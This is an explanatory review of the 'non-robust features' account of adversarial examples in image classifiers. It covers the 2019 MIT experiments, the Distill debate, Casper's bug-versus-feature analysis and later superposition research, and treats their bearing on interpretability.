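# Non-robust features in interpretability and alignment: how "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" was taken up

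## The 2019 claim and the experiments behind it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are especially prone to such errors, and researchers have long disagreed about why. In May 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and four colleagues at MIT, argued that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label well but that people cannot see. A classifier trained only for accuracy learns these patterns because they help it predict the label. A small change to the pixels can then reverse a pattern without visibly changing the picture, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

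*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* has six authors. Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Logan Engstrom contributed equally, and the other two are Brandon Tran and Aleksander Madry. The group's replies to critics, published in August 2019, list Engstrom first because the names are in alphabetical order. According to *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, an MIT News profile of Ilyas and Engstrom, the idea came late one night in Madry's lab, after hours of conversation.

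The paper found readers well beyond specialists in attacks on classifiers. Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as flukes of high-dimensional geometry or limited training data, which better engineering might remove. Ilyas and colleagues instead presented the weakness as a by-product of successful learning. They added that explanations of a model that relies on non-robust features cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, which mattered to anyone trying to interpret neural networks. *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited six comments on the paper, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah edited the exchange. The overview in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes intense interest on social media and in reading groups around the world. In *Adversarial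 Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether non-robust features are real aspects of the objective world.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

An attacker with access to a model can compute how its output changes with each pixel, shift each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the output worse, and repeat, while keeping the total change under a fixed limit. An adversarial example made for one model often fools others too, which is called transfer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, reported that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fooled networks trained from scratch with different settings, and even networks trained on a separate set of images. It is hard to see why this would happen if the attack exploited an accident in one network's training. Ilyas and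 colleagues argued that models trained on similar data learn similar useful patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one model also reverses it for another.

### Definitions and a worked example

To state the claim exactly, Ilyas and colleagues took a task with two classes and wrote the label y as +1 or −1. A *feature* in their sense is any function f that turns an input x into a real number, scaled so that its mean is zero and its variance one. They then sorted features by how well they track the label:

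- A feature is *useful* if its average agreement with the label, E[y·f(x)], is at least some positive number ρ.
- A useful feature is *robustly useful*, or simply robust, if E[min y·f(x+δ)] is at least some positive number γ, where the minimum runs over every change δ that the attacker may make. The feature still tracks the label after the worst change allowed.
- A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it is useful but the attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

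An invented example shows how a feature can predict the label well without being robust. Suppose the two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common and an attacker may shift each coordinate of the input by up to 0.2. Feature A is a coordinate that equals the label y 85% of the time and −y otherwise. Its correlation with the label is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The attacker can lower that by 0.2, to 0.50, so A is robust. Feature B comes from a coordinate that is always +0.1 or −0.1 and has the same sign as y 99% of the time. Dividing the coordinate by 0.1 gives the feature a variance of one and a correlation of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The division also turns a shift of 0.2 in the coordinate into a shift of 2 in the feature, so the attacker can lower the correlation to 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, and B is not robust.

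Ordinary training favours B because the training objective rewards only correlation with the label. A classifier that uses only B is right 99% of the time on untouched inputs and never right under attack, while one that uses only A is right 85% of the time in both cases. Adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case altered inputs, would push the classifier towards A and lower its accuracy on untouched inputs by 14 points.

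The paper also demonstrates this for two bell-shaped clouds of data, centred at μ and −μ with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little. The attacker's budget is measured in Euclidean distance, which ignores Σ. For a fixed total variance, the attacker does least damage when the data vary equally in every direction, because Euclidean distance then agrees with the distance implied by Σ. Adversarial training keeps the estimated centres but blends the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, so the classifier becomes less sensitive along directions like B's. Real data seem to have such directions too. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested datasets such as CIFAR-10 and found low-magnitude directions that help an ordinary classifier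 generalise but that a robust one cannot use.

### The robustified dataset

None of this shows that photographs contain features like B. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained models as stand-ins. Most of their detailed results are for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, where random guessing is 10% accurate.

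The researchers began with an adversarially trained network and treated the numbers in its second-to-last layer, from which it computes its answer, as the features it uses. For each training image, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until those numbers nearly matched the original's. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. Because the starting image had no connection with that label, any feature the robust network ignored should have lost its predictive value. They trained a new network on these "robustified" images without adversarial training and tested it on normal photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. Attack size is the Euclidean length of the change to an image, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

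| How the network was trained | Accuracy, untouched images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The control images produced no comparable improvement, so the gain came from the robust network's features, not the editing procedure.

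The robustified network is far weaker than the adversarially trained one, and the gap looks worse in later work. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on the change to each pixel. At a limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy and the robustified one 2.0%. They found that most of the successful attacks at that strength exploited non-robust features, which had re-emerged in the model even though its training images were supposed to lack them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found only limited robustness under stronger attacks. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of training images affects a network's vulnerability, but it is poor evidence that anyone has removed the non-robust features from those images.

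### Two mislabelled datasets

The stronger evidence comes from the opposite procedure, which keeps the non-robust features and makes the visible content useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a wrong target class, and applied a small adversarial change (of size at most 0.5) that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class. For example, a cat image that the network now classified as a ship entered the new training set with the label "ship", though it still looked like a cat.

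In the random version, they drew each image's target class at random. The labels therefore have almost no relation to what a person sees in the images. A new network trained on this data still classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly.

In the fixed-rule version, each image took the label of the next class on the list. Under CIFAR-10's usual numbering, every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". The visible content now predicts the training label very well, but that label is wrong. A network that learnt only the visible pattern would call every normal cat a deer and get nearly everything wrong. But Ilyas and colleagues' network got 43.7% of normal photographs right.

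It could not have done so if the adversarial changes were meaningless, as features A and B show. Suppose an attacker shifts B's coordinate by 0.2 towards the wrong class in every training input, and each input is then relabelled with that wrong class. B now agrees with the new label every time, while A, which still follows the old label, agrees with it only 15% of the time. A new model will learn to rely mainly on B, which is right 99% of the time on untouched inputs. Suppose instead that B were an equally faint coordinate that is unrelated to the class in untouched inputs, but on which the original model had put weight by accident. The attack would fool the original model just as well, and the new model would learn the coordinate just as readily. But on untouched inputs that coordinate would predict the class no better than chance, and anything the new model had learnt from A would lower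 its accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made the same argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to the *Distill* comments. They contrasted a "World 1", where attacks exploit features that are useless on natural images, with a "World 2", where attacks flip useful ones. Training on the altered images teaches a model something about normal photographs only in World 2.

Ilyas and colleagues checked which cues the fixed-rule network had learnt by scoring it against the shifted labels, where "deer" counts as the right answer for a cat. It reached only 16.2%. They then rebuilt the dataset with changes computed on an adversarially trained network, because such small changes rarely alter that kind of network's classifications. The result reversed, with the new network scoring 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Without strong non-robust cues, it learnt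 to match the visible patterns to the wrong labels.

This experiment also rules out a loophole in the definitions. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a feature could count as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. But an attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on the fixed-rule images would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on normal photographs.

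Another *Distill* commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data, including a model's own errors. One possible explanation is that the new network copies the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the effect appears across different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. They said it may well be copying features, as they had hypothesized, and that these features would help on normal photographs only if they carried information about those photographs.

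The basic finding has held up. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reimplemented the fixed-rule experiment for *Distill* and reproduced the result. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy on the random version and 33.4% on the fixed-rule version. The second figure is about ten points below the original but still more than three times chance. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) adds some theoretical support, proving for wide two-layer networks that adversarial changes contain enough information about the classes for a network to generalise from them.

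How useful non-robust features are is less settled. Li and colleagues tested images containing only robust or only non-robust features in four kinds of training, three of which learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10, in the worst of the four cases, the robust images gave 0.791 of the accuracy that normal images gave, and the non-robust images gave 0.307. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is consistent with the 2019 definition of a useful feature, which requires only correlation with a label, but it narrows what meeting that definition establishes.

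Ilyas and colleagues also used the fixed-rule images to test their account of transfer. They had made the images with a ResNet-50, a common image network, and they trained five architectures on them. If shared features cause transfer, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples should most often fool the architectures that learn most from these images. They found this pattern, though five architectures is a small sample.

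### Robust cues in the random version

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised the concern that the adversarial changes in the random version might add a faint trace of the target class's robust, visible features, and that the new network might be learning from that. To measure the effect, Goh took ten features from a robust linear model and trained a linear classifier on them alone. The classifier scored 23.5% on normal test images when trained on the random version, well above chance, and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-rule version, below chance.

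Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the paper's result for a nine-class subset of ImageNet, not its CIFAR-10 result of 63.3%. The robust cues could therefore account for a larger share of the result than Goh's comparison suggests, and Goh also described the estimate as a weak lower bound. The paper's own control also suggests a larger share. In that control, a new network trained on random-version images made with a robust network scored 25.2%.

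Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection and said it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-rule version. For example, random relabelling reduces feature A's correlation with the assigned label to zero, and an attack that shifts A by 0.2 towards that label raises the correlation to 0.2, which a model can learn from. Under a fixed rule that swaps the two labels, the correlation starts at −0.70, and the same attack raises it only to −0.50. A model that relied on A would still choose the wrong class, so this kind of leak cannot help. Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the fixed-rule result, which makes its 43.7% accuracy more reliable evidence than the higher 63.3% from random relabelling.

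### What the authors did not claim

The paper's title suggests a stronger claim than its authors intended. In their reply, they listed two claims they had not meant to make, one of which was that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They accepted that some arise from overfitting or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and they welcomed Nakkiran's (2019) construction, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, of examples that exploit no useful features. They argued that fixing every such bug would still leave a model vulnerable if it relied on non-robust features.

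Engstrom and colleagues argued that the dataset must be part of the cause of adversarial examples, because changing only the training images can make a network more robust. They did not claim it was the only cause. A useful non-robust feature may exist in the data without every model learning it, and they allowed that perhaps only certain architectures can.

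## The view that models rely on features people cannot understand

Ilyas and colleagues also drew conclusions about interpretability from their work on robustness. An ordinary classifier relies partly on non-robust features, and a faithful explanation of its answer must mention any it used. If people cannot make sense of these features, an explanation that includes them will puzzle readers, but leaving them out will misdescribe how the classifier reached its answer. In a blog post about the paper, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that getting explanations both faithful and understandable requires changing how the model is trained, not just working on it afterward.

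To find out what a part of a network responds to, researchers often generate an image that excites it strongly. The raw image tends to look meaningless, so they add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. Ilyas and colleagues objected that these constraints hide predictive patterns that the network uses. They argued that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Their blog post includes a story about aliens called Nets, who can see only a set of tiny images and sort them by patterns of their own. The Nets come across a human paper in which someone has added one of these patterns to a "2". To them the result is obviously a "4", and they cannot see why the paper treats the two images as the same.

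It is less clear how much an understandable explanation would leave out. In a Reddit thread about the paper, one reader suggested that classifiers rely mostly on robust features, since a classifier restricted to them loses little accuracy, and asked whether an explanation might still be worthwhile if it were unfaithful 10% of the time. Ilyas, posting as andrew_ilyas, replied that the restricted classifier shows only what happens when no other features are available. In the fixed-rule experiment, where the two kinds of feature conflicted, the network had followed the non-robust ones more. But Ilyas did not think anyone could say conclusively which kind matters more in general.

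The MIT group also uses the word "alignment", in a sense that AI safety readers may misunderstand. Madry gave a talk that Class Central lists as *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, and slides hosted by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines describe robust models as becoming more "perception aligned". Here the word means that a model responds to the same things in an image as a person does. In AI safety, it usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend, which none of these experiments tests.

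Engstrom's individual views are hard to separate from the group's, so the interpretability argument is best credited to all six authors. A fellowship profile from the MIT School of Engineering mentions an interest in making AI "more human aligned" and a plan to study non-robust features further, but it is written in the third person. Engstrom's quoted remarks in the MIT News profile are about arguing and editing. Ilyas, not Engstrom, said that the features are special only because "we as humans are not sensitive to them".

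### What adversarial training does to a network's features

If non-robust features make ordinary networks hard to read, a network that avoids them should be easier to read. The same six authors tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). They trained one ResNet-50 normally and another adversarially on photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. They found nearly identical results on the full ImageNet collection. For each network they studied the numbers in the second-to-last layer, which they called the image's representation.

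They first took pairs of unrelated photographs and adjusted one until its representation nearly matched the other's, using the same matching procedure that had produced the robustified dataset. With the ordinary network, the adjusted photograph often looked almost unchanged, but with the adversarially trained network it came to resemble the other photograph, even when that one showed a kind of object absent from the training data. A close match required much larger changes than those used in adversarial training, so the network's resistance to small attacks cannot fully explain the resemblance.

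They then picked a single number in the representation and adjusted an image to make that number as large as possible. The ordinary network produced pictures that looked meaningless or much like the starting image. The adversarially trained network produced recognisable concepts, and the same concept appeared from different starting images. It also appeared in the unaltered test photographs for which the number was highest. The researchers could add stripes to an existing photograph by stopping the procedure early.

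Constraints such as random jitter improved the ordinary network's pictures. But Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that a viewer then cannot tell which parts of a picture come from the network and which come from the constraint, and that even the improved pictures did not show consistent concepts.

The 2019 paper offers a mathematical reason why robust models might be easier to explain. Many explanations use the gradient, colouring each pixel by how much a small change to it would alter the output. For the two clouds of data centred at μ and −μ, the ordinary classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, which may be far from the direction between the two centres. In an invented example where μ is (1, 0.1) and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.01, the gradient points along (1, 10), about 79 degrees away from μ. Adversarial training blends Σ with the identity matrix, and if the constant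 λ in the paper's formula is 1, the angle falls to about 8 degrees. An explanation based on the gradient would then mostly show the large, obvious difference between the classes.

The pictures are good evidence that adversarial training makes a network easier to inspect with these tools. They are weaker evidence that the ordinary network's features are beyond understanding, because generating such a picture is itself a kind of attack. In an ordinary network, the procedure can raise the chosen number through tiny changes, so the image never has to become recognisable. If a unit responds to stripes in every natural photograph but can also be excited by some invisible pattern, it would fail the test just as badly as a unit that detects nothing a person could name. Adversarial training also produces a different network, usually a slightly less accurate one, and understanding that network does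 not explain the ordinary one.

### Bug world and feature world

Stephen Casper's "EIS IX: Interpretability and Adversaries" (February 2023) is the fullest treatment of the question on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Casper adopts the two possibilities that Nakkiran set out in *Distill*, which the MIT group called World 1 and World 2 in its reply. He calls them the "bug world", where attacks exploit accidents in a network, and the "feature world", where attacks flip useful features and should therefore fool other classifiers too.

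Casper goes through seven exhibits. Exhibit F concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The other six are as follows.

| Exhibit | Evidence | How the bug world could explain it | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Methods that make networks more robust tend to make them more interpretable, and the reverse | Both are effects of regularisation, which discourages a network from overfitting | Inconclusive |
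| B | Adversarial examples transfer between networks | Networks trained on the same task pick up the same faults | Inconclusive |
| C | Adversarial training lowers accuracy on untouched inputs | Adversarial training is a regulariser | Inconclusive |
| D | Networks learn to classify normal photographs from relabelled adversarial ones | Hard to explain; leaked robust cues account for little | Strong evidence for features |
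| E | Nakkiran made attacks that exploit no useful features | Genuine bugs exist | Neither world is entirely right, but some support for features |
| G | A mathematical approximation of neural networks reveals useful, uninterpretable features in the data | It is only an approximation, and real networks may not use these features | Weak evidence for features |

Very wide networks behave much like kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Exhibit G relies on this. Casper cites Nikolaos Tsilivis and Julia Kempe (2022), who analysed the matrix of similarities and found patterns that predict the label but make no sense to people. Their analysis needs only the dataset and the kernel approximation, not any particular trained network.

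Casper's opening summary is that adversarial examples are "definitively" features, but his verdicts on the six exhibits are more cautious. He judges three inconclusive and one weak, and the case rests mostly on exhibit D, the relabelling experiment. Later in the post he says the truth lies somewhere between the two worlds, though mostly in the feature world, which fits his evidence better.

Casper also concludes that networks, at least in vision, learn useful features that are both non-robust and uninterpretable, and that people probably cannot fully explain such networks through concepts they grasp intuitively. Exhibit D shows only that useful, non-robust features exist, because nobody in that experiment tried to understand them. The feature world's explanation of exhibit A is that the non-robust features and the uninterpretable ones are usually the same, but Casper judges that exhibit inconclusive.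 Exhibit G addresses interpretability, but he gives it little weight.

### Attacks that carry no useful features

Nakkiran's construction, which Casper lists as exhibit E, shows that a network can be sensitive to a change in its input that reflects no hidden concept. An ordinary attack only has to fool one network. Nakkiran trained ten more on the same data and searched for changes that fooled the first network while the other ten still answered correctly. The resulting changes affect only the first network.

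When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, ordinary attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time and transferred to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attacks succeeded almost as often, at 98.6%, but transferred only 0.8% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these attacks. The network trained on them scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learnt the visible content and nothing useful from the attack.

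Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result strengthened their account of transfer, because removing transfer also removed what a new network could learn. Their reply makes transfer somewhat better evidence than Casper's "inconclusive" suggests, because shared faults could explain why attacks transfer, but not why the attacks that transfer are also the ones from which a new network can learn something useful.

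Nakkiran's comparison figures fit less well with the claim that networks prefer non-robust features. With ordinary attacks under the per-pixel limit, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on the visible content. With attacks limited by Euclidean length, the order reversed, with 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. Which cues the network relies on more seems to depend on the kind of attack, so Ilyas's reply on Reddit holds for the original experiment but not for every version of it.

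Nakkiran also built a task in which vulnerability to adversarial examples comes entirely from overfitting. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all of 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, was fooled by changes of 0.01. It had still been robust after one pass through the data. The altered images contain no hidden concept that would explain the network's errors.

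### Shortcuts and artefacts

Li and colleagues question whether even the useful non-robust features are real. They start from backdoor attacks, in which a meaningless mark in the training images can cause a classifier to learn to give a chosen answer. They argue that a feature is therefore not real just because it predicts the label, and that a real feature should help under many kinds of training.

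Their images with only non-robust features failed this stricter test. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, such images gave 64.5% of normal accuracy when networks learnt from labels. They gave at most 14.1% under two methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. Conversely, non-robust images made with a contrastively trained network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but 18.7% under supervised learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

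The set-up may explain part of the gap. Each non-robust image in the main experiment was a normal-looking photograph with a faint added pattern, and only the pattern matched the label. Supervised training pushes a network to use whatever predicts the label, however faint. A network that learns without labels gains little from encoding the pattern, because the visible photograph gives it much more to match or reconstruct. It might ignore the pattern whether or not the pattern carries information about the class. The later proof by Kumano and colleagues that adversarial changes carry information about the classes does not settle this, since it concerns learning from labels.

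Even so, the result counts against the strongest form of the view, which holds that non-robust features are in the data and any capable system will find them. It is less helpful for explaining a particular supervised classifier, because that classifier uses those features anyway.

Cameron Buckner had already proposed calling patterns of this kind artefacts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* argues that the debate has wrongly assumed that whatever is not noise must be signal. Signal processing has a third category, the artefact, which can be useful for prediction but is partly a product of the processing method. A lens flare, for example, indicates where a light source is and how bright it is, but its appearance owes as much to the lens as to the light. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a signal with a sudden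 jump overshoots near the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but gives the wrong height for the signal there.

Almost nobody mistakes a lens flare for part of the scene, because people know what causes lens flares. If non-robust features are also artefacts, people might come to understand them through a theory of how networks produce them, but not by studying the images more closely.

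Buckner leaves open whether these features are artefacts. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot, and those contrasts are real. Networks that predict how proteins fold may likewise depend on complex patterns, spread along the whole molecule, that scientists had missed. Buckner suggests three ways to tell real features from artefacts: tracing which design choices produce which features, checking whether a feature reappears under very different methods, and testing whether intervening on it changes the thing under study. Li and colleagues in effect carried out the second check, and non-robust features did badly. But Buckner warns that the results of this check are hard to interpret until researchers know which design choices matter.

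### Imperceptible, brittle and incomprehensible

The 2019 abstract describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a feature can be brittle without being incomprehensible. A pattern is brittle if it is non-robust in the 2019 sense, and imperceptible if people do not notice it when they look at the image. It is incomprehensible only if people cannot work out what it is and why it predicts the label, even with instruments and time.

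Feature B, the faint coordinate that has the same sign as the label 99% of the time, is brittle and would probably be imperceptible in a photograph, yet one sentence describes it completely. Real non-robust features are surely more complicated, but their brittleness does not prove that people cannot understand them. Brittleness also depends on how far people decide an attacker may shift a feature, as Ilyas stressed on Reddit. Feature A, with its correlation of 0.70, becomes non-robust once an attacker may shift it by 0.7, but it is no harder to understand than before.

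People can also study some patterns they cannot perceive. In a *Distill* comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that models can classify images using only their high-frequency components, which contain the very fine detail. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another case of models learning from data that looks meaningless to people. But engineers can isolate fine detail with a filter, measure it and compare it across classes, so people may be able to explain it.

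Some evidence suggests that people can partly understand what fools a network. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019), who showed people nonsense images that networks classify confidently and asked which label a machine would choose. People did better than chance on most of the images. Those patterns were plainly visible, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether people can understand the faint changes studied in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features".

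*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) addresses non-robust features more directly, by testing a classifier for which only non-robust features were useful on images in which only robust features were useful. If the two kinds were unrelated, the classifier should have done no better than guessing, but it scored well above chance. The paper concludes that networks learn non-robust features that are closely entangled with robust ones, and that the non-robust ones may therefore be more interpretable than they seem. If so, some of what looks alien in a network could be a fragile response to things people already recognise, and would be hard to interpret because of how the network represents them.

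## The view that adversarial examples come from superposition

Superposition is one possible reason a network might respond strangely to things that people recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they could store more features than they had dimensions. Doing so also made the networks easier to attack. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic, and the corresponding author, Chris Olah, had edited the *Distill* exchange.

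"Toy Models of Superposition" cites Ilyas and colleagues only for the definition of a feature as any function of the input. It sets that definition aside because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two, though all three are functions of the input. The paper also rejects a definition limited to properties that people can understand. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, might discover an important chemical structure that people don't understand at first, and the definition should allow for such features. The paper's working definition of a feature is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

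They do not mention the 2019 argument when they discuss adversarial examples. The rival theory they cite there comes from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, which explains adversarial examples through high-dimensional geometry. They cite Engstrom and colleagues' work on robust representations for the link between robustness and interpretability.

### How interference makes a network vulnerable

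A layer with n neurons can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore give each of more than n features its own direction, but with some interference, meaning that one active feature makes others seem slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because few are active at once. In one demonstration, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

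The toy networks are trained to compress a list of feature values x with a matrix W and then rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of learned constants. Each row of WᵀW gives the contribution of every input feature to one output. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects the first output. With superposition, the row is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can also change the first output by changing the other features.

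Suppose that 100 other features interfere with the first and that ε is 0.3. Ignoring the ReLU, the most damaging perturbation of a given length points along the row, which has length √(1 + 100 × 0.09), or about 3.16. A perturbation of length r can move the first output by about 3.16r. If r is 0.1, the output moves by 0.32, although the attacker changes the first feature by only 0.03 and each of the others by less than 0.01. Nine-tenths of the effect comes from interference. Without superposition, the output could move by at most r, and that movement would accurately reflect an equal change in the first feature.

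Ordinary inputs rarely cause this problem, because few of the 100 features are active together and a negative constant in b can cancel small amounts of interference. An attacker can change all 100 at once, each in the harmful direction. Unlike in the 2019 account, the interfering features need not predict the first feature. This account also differs from Nakkiran's example of overfitting, because more data would not necessarily help. Elhage and colleagues point out that even with unlimited sparse data, the best toy network would still use superposition.

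To test the idea, they attacked networks trained at different levels of sparsity, using perturbations up to a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient attacks worked badly on very sparse data because the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time, which leaves no gradient to use. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the input.

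Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, but they listed what a "superposition maximalist" could explain. Robust networks would be less accurate because they must give up some features, and easier to interpret because the remaining features overlap less. Attacks would transfer between networks if the data largely determine which features overlap.

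### Casper's objections

Casper lists this result as exhibit F and judges it moderate evidence that adversarial examples are features, though he grants that they might be a by-product of useful packing, which would make them bugs. His first objection is that the experiment shows only a correlation. A network that has learnt more features may be easier to attack simply because it gives the attacker more to exploit.

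Casper also doubts the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of dimensions. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights in a layer would quadruple this number without changing any classification. A commenter replied that the size of the weights does matter in the toy networks, because they use the same matrix to compress and rebuild the input, and the training objective compares the output with the input. The commenter added that a finer measure in the same paper is unaffected by scale and broadly agrees with this one. Casper acknowledged that he had not had the shared matrix in mind.

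Casper considers his objection about network shape the most important. He argues that if narrow layers force more superposition, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of parameters, but he cites Huang and colleagues (2022) as finding the opposite. One commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow networks if both kinds learn the same features with the same number of neurons. Casper answered that if each layer carries a fixed amount of information about the input, a thin layer must hold more per neuron.

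The evidence on network shape is too weak for Casper's argument. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which appears to be the paper he means, reports that deep, narrow networks are more robust for a given amount of computation. But it found no substantial overall correlation between robustness and either depth or width. It also did not measure superposition, so it cannot show whether the narrow networks had more of it.

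### Intervening on superposition

Answering the objection about correlation requires experiments that change superposition and measure the effect on vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. Sparser features produced more superposition and more vulnerability, apart from a dip in vulnerability where the features lay in opposite pairs. They then trained networks on the same range of data with adversarial examples mixed in. At a given sparsity, these networks used less superposition, and in the pair the researchers compared, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

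In the toy networks, changing either superposition or robustness affected the other. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

Nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a network like ResNet18, an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making it more robust changes superposition, not the reverse. They fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet18 trained against attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features in a large dictionary. With the same number of features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and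 could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training concentrates a layer's activity in fewer directions, which would also make it easier to rebuild.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives another reason to doubt this view. It uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many neurons a network would need to encode its features without interference. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was demanding for the network's size. When the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, adversarial training could increase the number while improving robustness. If this measure is sound, a network can become more robust without using less superposition.

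Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active in ResNet18 before and after an attack. In the last stage they measured, the average rose from 126 on untouched images to 351 under a strong attack that takes many small steps. This fits the idea that attacks work by combining many slight effects. A weaker, single-step attack raised the average only to 128. A plotting error in the original published figure exaggerated the differences, and they corrected it in September 2025.

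### Crowded classes

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy task in which they could check whether an attack had fooled the network. Each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this evidence through m dimensions. After each attack, they recomputed the right answer and counted a success only if that answer was unchanged and the network got it wrong. When m equalled k, so that every class could have its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

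Their other results are also relevant to Casper's suggestion that an attacker benefits simply from a larger number of features. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The second network was far harder to fool even though it had more classes, so how crowded the classes are seems to matter more than their number alone.

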